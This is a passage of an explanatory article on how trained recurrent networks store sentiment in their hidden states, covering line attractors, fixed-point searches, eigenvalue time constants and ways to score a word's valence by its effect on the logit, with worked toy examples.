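# Finding word valence and sentiment in the hidden states of recurrent neural networks

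## Recurrent networks, hidden states and word valence

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a summary of what it has processed so far. When the sequence is a text, the items are tokens (roughly, words) and the summary is a vector, often of a few hundred numbers, called the hidden state. One of the simpler tasks for such a network is sentiment classification, in which it labels a review "positive" or "negative". To do this well, the network has to keep some record in its hidden state of how favourable the review has been so far. Researchers have tried to find that record and to work out how individual words change it.

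### How a network reads a review

Write x_t for the vector that stands for token number t, and h_t for the hidden state once the network has processed that token. Every recurrent network then has the form

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

with the same function F at every step. Training sets the numbers inside F, and usually the starting state h_0 as well. The input x_t can be a "one-hot" vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. It can also be a shorter learned vector, an embedding. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, used embeddings of 128 numbers for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens.

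After the last token, a readout turns the hidden state into a single score, the logit:

logit = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight per unit of the hidden state, w·h is the weighted sum of the units, and b is a constant. A logit above zero means "positive". The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%. A researcher can also apply the same w and b partway through the text to get a running prediction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, do this with short invented reviews such as "This movie is awesome. I like it."

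In the teaching slides *Sequence Models*, Boyd-Graber builds a network small enough to run by hand. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, the count of positive words so far and the count of negative words so far. The input is (1, 0) for a positive word, (0, 1) for a negative word and (0, 0) for any other word, and F adds the input to the old state. The output is the first count minus the second, so w = (1, −1) and b = 0. On "This movie is an exquisite masterpiece despite the questionable title", the state stays at (0, 0) for four words, moves to (1, 0) at "exquisite", (2, 0) at "masterpiece" and (2, 1) at "questionable", and the final output is 1. We know where this network stores sentiment because Boyd-Graber chose the location, which nobody does for a trained network.

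Four designs of F appear repeatedly in the literature on sentiment. The descriptions below use the single notation that Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) give for all four in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*.

- The vanilla RNN multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function s, such as tanh: h_t = s(W^h h_{t−1} + W^x x_t + b^h). It computes the whole state afresh at every token, so anything worth keeping has to survive that recomputation each time.
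- The update-gate RNN, which Collins and colleagues introduced, computes a candidate state c_t in the same way and then blends it with the old state: h_t = g_t·h_{t−1} + (1 − g_t)·c_t. The gate g_t has one number between 0 and 1 for each unit, and the network computes it from the old state and the input. Where the gate is near 1, the unit keeps its old value.
- The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, first appeared in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). It does the same blending and adds a reset gate, which can keep the old state out of the candidate. Each unit has its own pair of gates, so some units can follow the last few words while others hold on to something much older.
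- The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, carries two vectors forward: h_t and a separate memory cell. An input gate and a forget gate control what enters and what stays in the cell, and an output gate controls how much of the cell shows in h_t. The full state therefore includes the memory cell, and in the LSTMs of Aitken and colleagues it has 512 numbers, 256 in each vector.

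Papers differ on whether a high value of the GRU's update gate keeps or replaces old content. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) define the gate so that a value near 1 replaces the old content, the reverse of the convention above. They explain that gates help because a gated unit can add new content without overwriting the old, which lets an early feature last and lets the training error signal travel back through many steps without vanishing.

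Collins and colleagues compared the capacity of vanilla and gated RNNs, with hundreds to thousands of tuning runs for each architecture and task. The vanilla RNN had slightly higher capacity than the gated designs but was far harder to train. They also estimated that a recurrent network can store about one real number from its input history per hidden unit. On that estimate, a state of 256 units can hold a couple of hundred numbers. Classifying a review as positive or negative takes only one number at the end, and it could be in many different places in the state.

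### The task, the data and a simple rival

Most of the later work builds on *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues. They trained all four architectures on three collections of English text: 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, 50,000 strongly polarised film reviews from IMDB, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on held-out validation data. They report that the average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so a network has to retain evidence from the opening lines over many words.

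During training, the network reads the words of a review and then receives one label for the whole text, positive or negative. It never receives ratings for individual words such as "delicious" or "mediocre", so any difference it learns between them is a by-product of learning to classify whole reviews.

The usual rival is the bag-of-words model, which gives every word in the vocabulary one weight and adds the weights up:

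score = b + β(word 1) + β(word 2) + … + β(word T)

Researchers fit the weights by logistic regression on the same labelled reviews. The model ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same score. It can also be seen as a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, where F adds the next word's weight to the running total. Its accuracy is still close to that of a trained recurrent network. The table gives test accuracies from the 2019 study and, for IMDB, also the figures that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo reported a year later.

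| Model | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB (2019) | IMDB (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 79.74% | 88.53% | 89.47% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 78.09% | 87.08% | 89.55% |
| Update-gate RNN | 95.67% | 77.74% | 87.96% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 80.25% | 86.86% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 80.09% | 86.93% | 91.59% |

On IMDB in 2019, the bag of words beat every recurrent network. A year later, the LSTM led it by about two points and the other three networks were level with it, so the earlier ranking probably partly reflected how well the networks were trained. The gated networks beat the bag of words most consistently on Yelp, where the GRU makes a bit over a third fewer errors. But even on Yelp, adding up words without regard to order classifies more than 93% of reviews correctly. A sentiment network can therefore do most of its task with something like a running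 sum, and evidence that its hidden state holds anything richer has to come from the few per cent of reviews that the bag of words gets wrong.

### Three senses of word valence

"Valence" means how positive or negative a word is, and researchers use the term for at least three quantities measured in different ways.

A word's human-rated valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people say it is when they see it on its own. Boyd-Graber's small network has this kind of judgement built into its input, since a person chose to encode "exquisite" as (1, 0) and "questionable" as (0, 1).

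Valence by association with labels is how much more often a word appears in positive reviews than in negative ones in a given collection of texts. Aitken and colleagues count how often each word occurs under each label and call the counts the word's "evidence vector". The bag-of-words weight β refines this measure. Because the regression fits all the weights together, a word that merely tends to appear alongside "awful" need not get a negative weight. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose their positive, negative and neutral words by these weights, so when they write that a word "has positive valence", they mean that it is associated with the positive label.

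A word's valence by effect on the network is how far, and in which direction, the word moves the hidden state or the logit when the network processes it. The same word can have a different value in a network trained on different data, or even in one that differs only in its random initialization.

The word "amazing" is positive in three senses. People would call it positive, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo list it among the hundred words with the largest positive bag-of-words weights on Yelp, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that it moves the state of their LSTM towards a positive prediction.

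The valence of "unpredictable" depends more on context. Turney (2002) pointed out in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* that "unpredictable steering" is a complaint about a car, while "unpredictable plot" could be praise for a film. (*Measuring Praise and Criticism*, a later paper on the same method, more cautiously calls the film sense positive "or neutral".) A person who rates the word alone has to pick one sense or choose a rating between the two. Its association with labels should be negative in car reviews and might well be positive in film reviews, but a bag-of-words model fitted to both has to give it a single weight. In a recurrent network, the same word can have different effects after different openings, because F depends on the old state as well as the input. In "unpredictable steering", however, the noun arrives one step after the adjective. The network can use the earlier part of the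 review to treat the adjective as negative, or it can correct its state when it reads "steering", but the noun cannot alter the step at which the network read "unpredictable".

Turney's own measure was similar to association with labels, but he had no labelled training data. He took two-word phrases from reviews and used a search engine to count how often each appeared within ten words of "excellent" and within ten words of "poor". A phrase's score was the logarithm of the ratio of these counts, corrected for how common the two reference words are. He classified a review as a recommendation if the average score of its phrases was above zero. This was correct for 74% of 410 reviews, with 84% accuracy for cars but only 66% for films. A phrase's associations can differ widely from the reviewer's opinion. One misclassified review gave *The Matrix* five stars but contained the phrase "more evil",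 which scored −4.384. Turney pointed out that an evil character does not make a movie bad, and the reviewer had meant the phrase as praise for the villain.

None of the three senses implies that a network feels anything.

### Decodable, used, meaningful

Suppose a researcher finds a quantity in the hidden state that rises with praise and falls with complaint. This finding might support three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

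The weakest claim is that sentiment can be decoded from the state, meaning that some classifier, given h, predicts the text's label better than chance. This shows that the state contains the information, but the network may not use it. In Boyd-Graber's network, for example, the state's two numbers add up to exactly how many opinion words the review has contained so far, so that total can be decoded without error. Yet the total doesn't affect the output, which is the difference between the two counts and stays the same if both rise by five.

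Showing that a network uses the information decoded from its hidden state requires changing the state and observing the effect. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found a few directions in which words like "not" and "extremely" move the hidden state, then ran the network on test reviews while removing the state's components along those directions at every step. The network lost its handling of context but still added up ordinary positive and negative words. Such experiments need a control because any damage to the state might do some harm. In a related test on the starting state, they removed an equal number of random directions, and accuracy did not change.

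The strongest claim is that the network represents what the words mean, and showing that it uses information about word valence does not establish this. In Boyd-Graber's network, the counts of positive and negative words are decodable and completely determine the output. But "exquisite" and "masterpiece" enter as the same vector, (1, 0), so the network cannot distinguish them, just as it cannot distinguish "movie" from "despite". A trained network with a separate input for each word has a better claim to representing meaning, but neither decoding nor deletion by itself shows how much better.

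### From single units to the whole state

Most hidden units in a trained recurrent network have no clear interpretation, which makes it hard to find sentiment by plotting each unit as the network reads a review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues open their paper with such a plot, showing every hidden unit of an LSTM over the first 150 tokens of a positive review and of a negative one. They call the traces "inscrutable", and it is impossible to tell from them which review is which. Earlier researchers had found a few units that track something recognisable, including one network's famous "sentiment neuron". But Maheswaranathan and colleagues also cite evidence that interpretable units matter no more to a network's performance than the others do, so a catalogue of them could give quite a wrong idea of how the network works.

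The readout equation shows why looking at single units can be misleading. The logit is a weighted sum over all units, so it can track sentiment even when no single unit does. A small change to Boyd-Graber's network produces this behavior. Let p and n be its counts of positive and negative words, and let the first unit hold p + 2n and the second 2p + n. Both units now increase at every positive or negative word, so neither trace looks like sentiment. The second minus the first is still p − n, so a readout of w = (−1, 1) gives the same classification as before. A patient reader might notice this with two units, but plotting units one by one is hopeless when there are 256 and each mixes in other information.

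Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore treated the whole vector as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They studied how that point moves as the network reads and where it settles when the input stops. They found a line attractor, which is a line of resting states, and the point's position along it stores the network's running estimate of sentiment.

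## Fixed points and the line that stores sentiment

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero:

h* = F(h*, 0)

With zero input, every state of Boyd-Graber's word-counting network is a fixed point, because F only adds the input to the old state. The network therefore keeps both of its counts indefinitely, along with their sum, which the readout doesn't use. Suppose we change the network slightly so that, at each step, it halves the sum of its two numbers and leaves their difference unchanged before adding the input. With no further input, the state (2, 1) becomes (1.25, 0.25), then (0.875, −0.125), and approaches (0.5, −0.5). The sum falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75 and keeps shrinking toward zero, while the difference, which the readout w = (1, −1) computes, stays at 1.

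The fixed points of this altered network are the states (a, −a), for any number a. They form a line, and every state off the line moves to the nearest point on it, so the network has a line attractor. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) lists eye position and heading direction among the quantities that brains may store in "continuous attractors", a general term for lines, rings and other continuous sets of fixed points.

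In this example, the line follows directly from the definition of F, but a researcher has to search for it in a trained network with hundreds of units and several gates.

### Searching for fixed points

The obvious method is to run the network on zeros until it stops moving, but this finds only stable fixed points. It misses saddles, which draw the state in along most directions and push it away along one or a few. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds both, and Golub and Sussillo released a software toolbox for it in 2018. For a network that updates once per token, the procedure is:

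1. Run the trained network on ordinary texts and record the hidden states it visits.
2. Pick a random sample of these states as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust h by numerical optimization to make q = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖² as small as possible. Here N is the number of units, so q is the average squared change per unit in one step with zero input.
4. Keep the points at which q ends up below a chosen threshold.
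5. Approximate the network by a linear system around each of these points and compute its eigenvalues.

The optimizer changes only h, not the network's weights. The starting points matter because q usually has many minima, and a network can have fixed points that it never comes near when it processes real text. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started their search from 10,000 states that their networks had visited while classifying reviews.

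In one example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles. Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of an input pulse and showed that the network passes close to a saddle when it switches from one stored combination to another. A sentiment network could have worked similarly, with one stable fixed point for "positive" and another for "negative".

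The search can also stop where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak argue that these "slow points" are worth analysing too. A linear approximation is useful wherever the leftover drift is small compared with the effect under study, provided the curvature of F is also small there.

### How long a change lasts

Let Δh be a small displacement of the state from a fixed point h*. To a first approximation, it changes from one token to the next by the rule

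Δh_t = J^rec Δh_{t−1} + J^inp x_t

The recurrent Jacobian J^rec is a matrix that describes how a small change in each unit now affects every unit at the next step. The input Jacobian J^inp does the same for small changes in the input. Both are derivatives of F, so a researcher can compute them directly from the trained weights.

An eigenvector of J^rec is a direction in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks a displacement, by a factor called the eigenvalue λ. The altered word counter has an eigenvalue of 1 along (1, −1), the direction of its line, and 0.5 along (1, 1). In larger networks some eigenvalues are complex numbers. The displacement then rotates as it grows or shrinks, and the size |λ| gives the rate of growth or shrinkage.

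After k tokens, a displacement along an eigenvector has shrunk to |λ|^k of its original size. To express this as a memory span, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set it equal to the standard formula for exponential decay, e^(−k/τ), and solve for τ:

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

This time constant is the number of tokens after which about 37% of the displacement is left. The table applies the formula to four eigenvalues and shows how much of the displacement remains after 10 tokens and after 175, the average length of a Yelp review.

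| Size of eigenvalue | Time constant (tokens) | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network loses most of what it gathered from the opening of a review if the eigenvalue is 0.99, but keeps most of it if the eigenvalue is 0.999. When the eigenvalue is exactly 1, a change along the corresponding eigenvector neither fades nor grows, and the fixed point is called "marginally stable" in that direction. Above 1, the change grows until the linear approximation no longer holds.

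A perfect line attractor is easy to recognise from its eigenvalues. At every fixed point, one eigenvalue equals 1 and its eigenvector points along the line, while the other eigenvalues are all clearly smaller than 1 in magnitude.

### The line in the 2019 networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for this structure in networks of four architectures trained on three datasets, with the LSTM trained on Yelp as their main example. They first collected its hidden states over 1,000 test reviews and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, while the states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more. In a plot of the trained network's states along the top two directions, the state started near the middle and moved in small steps towards one end for a positive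 review and the other end for a negative one.

A low-dimensional path is not necessarily an attractor, since the state might keep its position only while words keep pushing it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore derived four predictions from the hypothesis that the network has a line attractor. The fixed points should form a line pointing in the same direction as the readout. They should attract nearby states and then hold them almost still. Positive and negative words should have clearly separable effects on the state, and the network should accumulate those effects along the line.

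To see what happens when the input stops, they started the LSTM from randomly chosen states it had visited and fed it zeros. In every case, the state's speed relative to the length of the state vector fell close to zero within a few steps, and it was often small from the start. So while the network processes a review, its state is usually close to a point where it would barely move without input. The search then found about 500 fixed points for each architecture, using a threshold of q < 10^−8.

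The fixed points of the LSTM lay along a curve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose the plotting directions to fit the hidden states, but these directions also captured nearly all the variation among the fixed points, which suggests that the network operates close to its fixed points. They also checked the curve in the full space using locally linear embedding, which reconstructs a curve from the distances between neighbouring points. This gave each fixed point a coordinate between −1 and 1 that matched its position in the plot.

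The main direction of the curve, called m, lined up with the readout vector w, so moving along the curve changes the logit. Some alignment is unsurprising, because training rewards a network for ending positive and negative reviews on opposite sides of the readout. But the training labels don't require a continuous range of resting states. A network with only two could still label every review, though it would lose the difference between faint and strong praise once its state settled.

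The eigenvalues also fit the hypothesis. Nearly all modes (the independent patterns of change described by the eigenvectors) were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, the next two around 100, and the rest faded faster. A change in the state early in a review has therefore practically disappeared by the end, unless it is along one of those few slow modes.

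If the slowest mode corresponds to movement along the line, its eigenvector, r₁, should point along m, so that any lasting change moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the overlap between r₁ and m at every fixed point and found it was high compared with the overlap between random directions. In a space of 256 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high overlap at hundreds of points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Positive and negative words also pushed the state in opposite directions along the line. Word-by-word measurements of this effect are in the next section.

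The same arrangement appeared in every combination of architecture and dataset except the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, whose states showed an unstable oscillation. That network was also the only one that did worse than the bag of words on Yelp, so it may have been poorly trained rather than have found an equally good alternative. Either way, training a recurrent network on sentiment does not guarantee a clean line. The twelve networks are also a selected sample, since each was the best of its kind on the validation data.

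Networks trained on other tasks that involve accumulating evidence have developed similar structures. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* reviews earlier work and reports that recurrent networks trained to integrate evidence usually operate near a low-dimensional attractor, with much the same dynamics in several architectures. In *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, networks trained on questions about cause and effect had a separate line attractor for each question. According to *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), the attractor generally has N − 1 dimensions when there are N categories, so it need not be a line. Fixed points can also be unstable. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) used the same threshold of 10^−8 to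 search networks that sort user requests into seven intents, and found saddles as well as stable points.

### How fixed are the fixed points?

The threshold for q allows some movement. In a network of 256 units, for example, a q of 10^−8 means that the squared length of the change in one step is 256 × 10^−8, so the change has a length of about 0.0016. A state that kept moving in one direction at this speed would travel 0.28 over 175 tokens of zero input. Whether that is far depends on the length of the line. In a GRU, where each unit stays between −1 and 1, the state can have a length of at most 16, but the line may be far shorter. Many of the accepted points will also move much more slowly than the threshold allows.

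Researchers choose different thresholds. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point only when q is below 10^−10. *JEDI* (2026) uses a tolerance of 10^−15 for a network trained on a memory task and 10^−9 for recordings from the motor cortex. The fixed-point finder in the Python toolbox canns defaults to a final threshold of 10^−8. The definition of q also varies. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo take half the squared length of the change without dividing by the number of units, which makes q 128 times larger for the same state of a 256-unit network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, so the shape of the line does not seem to depend on the threshold. But no threshold above zero can distinguish a line of true fixed points from a line of very slow points.

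If the eigenvalue along a straight line is 0.999 everywhere, the drift changes by 0.001 per token for each unit of distance along the line, so it can be zero at only one point. At a distance of 1.6 from that point, the state drifts back by 0.0016 per token, the most the threshold allows in a network of 256 units. Every point within that distance would pass the test, so a search could return hundreds of "fixed points" from a line that contains only one true fixed point.

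Sussillo and Barak found something close to this in a trained network. They gave a network of 100 units a series of pulses and trained it to output the average of the last two. The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two fixed points, whereas an ideal solution would store the two values as a position on a plane of fixed points. States on the sheet moved slowly, and Sussillo and Barak traced their movement over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 30 seconds for an ordinary trial. When they added random noise to the recurrent weights, the sheet stayed in roughly the same place but its points drifted faster. The output drifted too, but with moderate noise the mean squared error was still below 0.01. They point out that few realistic tasks need infinite memory, so training may only need to produce slow points.

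Ságodi and colleagues explain why exact continuous attractors should be rare. In one of their examples, two units inhibit each other with a strength of exactly 1, and the states in which both activities are positive and add up to 1 form a line of fixed points. If the strength falls to 0.99, the difference between the activities decays with a time constant of 100 and the network settles in a single state. At 1.01, the difference grows until the state reaches one end of the line. Almost any small change to the weights has one of these effects. In a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction, random changes broke a ring of fixed points into between 2 and 12 isolated ones.

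The curve itself survives, though. Ságodi and colleagues draw on a theorem by Fenichel, which says that after a small enough change to the dynamics an attracting curve remains close to the old one, and that any movement along it is slow. They also prove a converse. If the speed along such a curve is nowhere greater than η, a change to the dynamics of size η or less is enough to turn it into an exact continuous attractor. The drift that q measures is thus more than a nuisance in the search, since it indicates how far the network is from having a true line attractor. (Their proofs are for systems that change continuously in time, so they apply to a network that updates once per token only by analogy.)

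Both results require the state to approach the curve much faster than it moves along it. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode lasts about ten times as long as the next two, which is a real but not huge separation over the length of a review. A change along one of those two faster modes is still at 90% of its original size ten tokens later. The state can therefore stay off the line for some time within a paragraph, and the line best describes what lasts from the beginning of a review to its end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that several modes probably contribute to the network's performance, but they studied only the slowest one for simplicity.

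*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) tested memory networks over durations far longer than those used in training. The speed of the drift limited the error over short periods, but the arrangement of the resting states mattered more over long ones. One type of network kept a smooth continuum of resting states, and its error grew steadily over 2,000 steps. Gated networks had broken the continuum into separate basins, each of which pulled nearby states to one resting value. This caused a small rounding error at first but kept the error from growing indefinitely. According to the survey of earlier theory in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026), irregularities in the connections can break up a continuum in this way.

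A sentiment network might have either arrangement. Running it on zero inputs for thousands of steps would help to distinguish them, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues report only that the state slows down within the first few steps. The distinction probably matters little for classifying reviews. A review is only a couple of hundred tokens long, which gives a slow drift little time to move the state, and the drift changes the label only if it carries the state across the boundary between positive and negative. The distinction would matter more for reading fine gradations of sentiment from the state, since discrete basins would merge nearby values.

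### What counts as no input

All of these points are fixed for an input of zero, which never occurs in a review. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked whether "no input" in the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues should mean zero, the average of all words or the average of all neutral words. The choice can matter a great deal because a different constant input gives a different dynamical system. For example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input with 51 possible values. For each value, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation that did not exist without the input.

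Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tried linearizing around the average embedding of all words in their network, which was less than 0.008 away from the zero vector, and the results did not change. Zero is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an average word, but this does not establish that the network would settle at the same fixed points if it processed "the" repeatedly. Because the gates depend on the input, even a word with no sentiment can change how fast other information fades. The average also gives a rare word as much weight as "the", which is far more common in real text. Repeating the search with the average neutral word as the input, as the reviewer's question suggests, would be a closer test of what happens between the words in a review that carry sentiment.

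### Where the linear description fails

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested how well the linear systems describe the LSTM by using them to predict the next hidden state. At every token, they used the linear system of the nearest fixed point. The error was around 10% of the length of the true next state. They call this small, but a single word may also change the state by only a small fraction of its length, so the error could be as large as the word's effect. Comparing the error with the size of that change would be more informative.

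The errors also accumulate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linear and nonlinear versions for many steps, the two trajectories diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. They conclude that no single linear system can replace the LSTM.

However, a linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly on the reviews was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear systems are not too weak for the task. The logit of a linear recurrent network is a sum with one term per word, and each term depends only on the word and its distance from the end of the text. Such a model can give later words more weight than earlier ones, but "not" cannot change the effect of "bad". Its accuracy fits the finding that a bag of words does nearly as well as the recurrent networks. The linearized LSTM therefore performed poorly because of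 the approximation, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues also conclude.

Several linear systems can approximate a network better than one. Sussillo and Barak replaced their moving-average network with 2,000 linear systems, one for each slow point, and at each moment used the system whose slow point was closest to the current state. After a new pulse, this came close to reproducing how the full network updated its two stored values, with a mean squared error of 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the one before it. The inputs were simple pulses several seconds apart, so the state had time to return to the sheet between them, whereas in a review a new word arrives at every step.

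The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about "no input" also pointed out how much the line varies along its length. The time constants and the error of the linear approximation differ between fixed points, and the speed of the drift probably does too. The slowest mode of the LSTM lasts for hundreds of tokens at some points and thousands at others, so how long the network retains an early remark may depend on how favourable the rest of the review has been. The reviewer suggested using such differences to work out what makes a network perform well, for instance by checking whether evidence accumulates faster where the drift is larger. The published paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues shows some of this variation in its plots but does not relate it to the network's errors.

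### A missing experiment

Neither the 2019 paper nor its 2020 sequel reports an experiment that removes the line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo instead deleted the directions that handle context and two modes that fade within tens of tokens. The evidence that the network uses the line comes mainly from geometry and derivatives. This is better evidence than successful decoding would be, because the recurrent Jacobian describes how the network itself would respond to a small change in its state. But the description is accurate only for small changes near a fixed point, and its errors build up over a whole review.

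One way to test whether the network stores sentiment along the line would be to push the state a short distance along it halfway through a review, then let the network continue as usual. With an eigenvalue of 0.999 and 88 words still to come, about 92% of the resulting shift in the logit should remain at the end. A push of the same size in a random direction off the line should mostly have faded by then. Deleting the state's component along the line would not settle the question, because the line points in nearly the same direction as the readout. Deleting that component from the final state would remove most of the logit no matter where the network had stored its running estimate until then.

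## Scoring a word by its effect on the output

To measure a word's valence by its effect on the network, a researcher runs the network twice, once with the word and once with a zero input at the same step, and compares the logits. The result depends on when the researcher compares them. A word might raise the logit by 1 as the network reads it but by only 0.5 at the end of the review, because part of the change fades. Another word might not change the logit until several tokens later. It therefore helps to score the immediate and lasting effects separately.

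### The immediate score

Suppose the network is at a fixed point h* on the line, so that nothing is left over from recent words. The immediate score of a word x is

w·[F(h*, x) − F(h*, 0)]

This is the change in the logit at the step where the network reads the word. The constant b cancels. Since h* is an approximate fixed point, F(h*, 0) is close to h*, and subtracting F(h*, 0) removes any remaining slow drift. The formula also works for other starting states, such as the state just after "not".

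Researchers often use the linear form of this score instead:

w·J^inp x

Here J^inp is the input Jacobian at h* and zero input. If the inputs are one-hot vectors, J^inp has one column for each word, and the product w·J^inp is a row with one score per word. For the GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on Yelp, the row has about 90,000 scores. They compare it to the weights β of a bag-of-words model, which also give each word a fixed number but are fit directly to labels instead of being computed from a trained network.

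The linear form can be wrong when a word has a large effect. If a tanh unit is at zero and a word adds 2 to its input, the derivative predicts a change of 2, but the unit rises only to 0.96. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo checked the approximation in a GRU trained on a tiny invented language, whose words were worth between −2 and 2 points each. The linear form gave about 92% of the full change in the logit. This result is encouraging, but a real vocabulary contains many more kinds of word.

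### The part that lasts

After k further tokens of zero input, the linearized network has turned the word's effect on the state into (J^rec)^k J^inp x. To find out which part of it survives, we need two vectors for each mode of the recurrent Jacobian, a right eigenvector r and a left eigenvector l:

J^rec r = λr  and  l^T J^rec = λl^T

The eigenvectors in the previous section were right eigenvectors, the directions in which the modes move the state. The left eigenvector determines how much of a given push enters the mode, and this amount is l·Δh. If each pair is scaled so that l·r = 1, the word's effect on the logit after k tokens is a sum over all modes:

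Σ_a λ_a^k (w·r_a)(l_a·J^inp x)

Each term multiplies the amount of the word's effect that enters the mode, the fraction that survives for k tokens, and the extent to which the mode shows in the logit. At k = 0 the terms add up to the immediate score w·J^inp x. As k grows, the fast modes disappear. If the eigenvalue of the slowest mode is close to 1, the sum approaches

lasting score = (w·r₁)(l₁·J^inp x)

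Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the second factor, l₁·J^inp x, the input projection. It measures how far the word has moved the state along the line once its other effects on the state have faded. The first factor converts that distance into a change in the logit.

In general J^rec is not symmetric, since one unit can feed another without receiving anything back. A push that points away from the line can therefore still end up moving the state along it. If J^rec were symmetric, l₁ and r₁ would point in the same direction, and a researcher could find the lasting part of an effect by projecting it perpendicularly onto the line.

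The number of tokens that must follow a word before its lasting score applies depends on the gap between the slowest mode and the others. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the next two modes have time constants of around 100 tokens, so they still hold about 61% of their input after 50 tokens. Including these modes in the sum would give a more accurate score for a review of average length. A network may also retain more than one quantity indefinitely. With ordered star ratings, Aitken and colleagues found a two-dimensional attractor that tracks sentiment and intensity, and a score based on a single mode would miss part of what such a network retains. A researcher can avoid choosing modes by running the real network on the word followed by, say, 50 zeros, and comparing the logit with that of a run on zeros alone.

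### A two-unit example

Consider a linearized network with two units and

J^rec = [[1, 0.3], [0, 0.5]],  w = (1, 0)

At each step, the first unit keeps its value and adds 0.3 times the second unit's value, and the second unit's value halves. The readout uses only the first unit, so the logit changes by that unit's value.

The slowest mode has an eigenvalue of 1, with r₁ = (1, 0) and l₁ = (1, 0.6), so the line of fixed points runs along the first unit's axis. The 0.6 in l₁ is the total that the second unit passes to the first as it decays to zero (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + …).

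Three example words have effects on the state, J^inp x, of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −1). The table shows what happens to each effect over the tokens that follow.

| Tokens after the word | Effect (1, 0) | Effect (0, 1) | Effect (0.6, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.3, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.25) | (0.15, −0.25) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.525, 0.125) | (0.075, −0.125) |
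| Eventually | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0) |

The word with effect (1, 0) moves the state directly along the line, so its immediate and lasting scores are both 1.

The word with effect (0, 1) has an immediate score of 0. One token later, the second unit has added 0.3 to the first, which raises the logit by 0.3. The second unit has dropped to 0.5, so it adds 0.15 at the next step and 0.075 at the one after. The logit ends up 0.6 higher. The left eigenvector gives the same total directly, since (1, 0.6)·(0, 1) = 0.6. The word's immediate score makes it look neutral, but its effect on the final prediction is more than half that of the first word. Something similar could happen in an LSTM if a word enters the memory cell while the output gate is nearly closed, because the change would reach the readout only once the gate opened.

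The word with effect (0.6, −1) immediately raises the logit by 0.6. But the second unit now holds −1, which lowers the logit by 0.3 at the next step, then by 0.15, then by 0.075, and so on. These reductions add up to 0.6, so the lasting score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The word therefore adds the full 0.6 if it is the last word of a review, but makes practically no difference in the middle of a long one.

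### Fixing the sign and the scale

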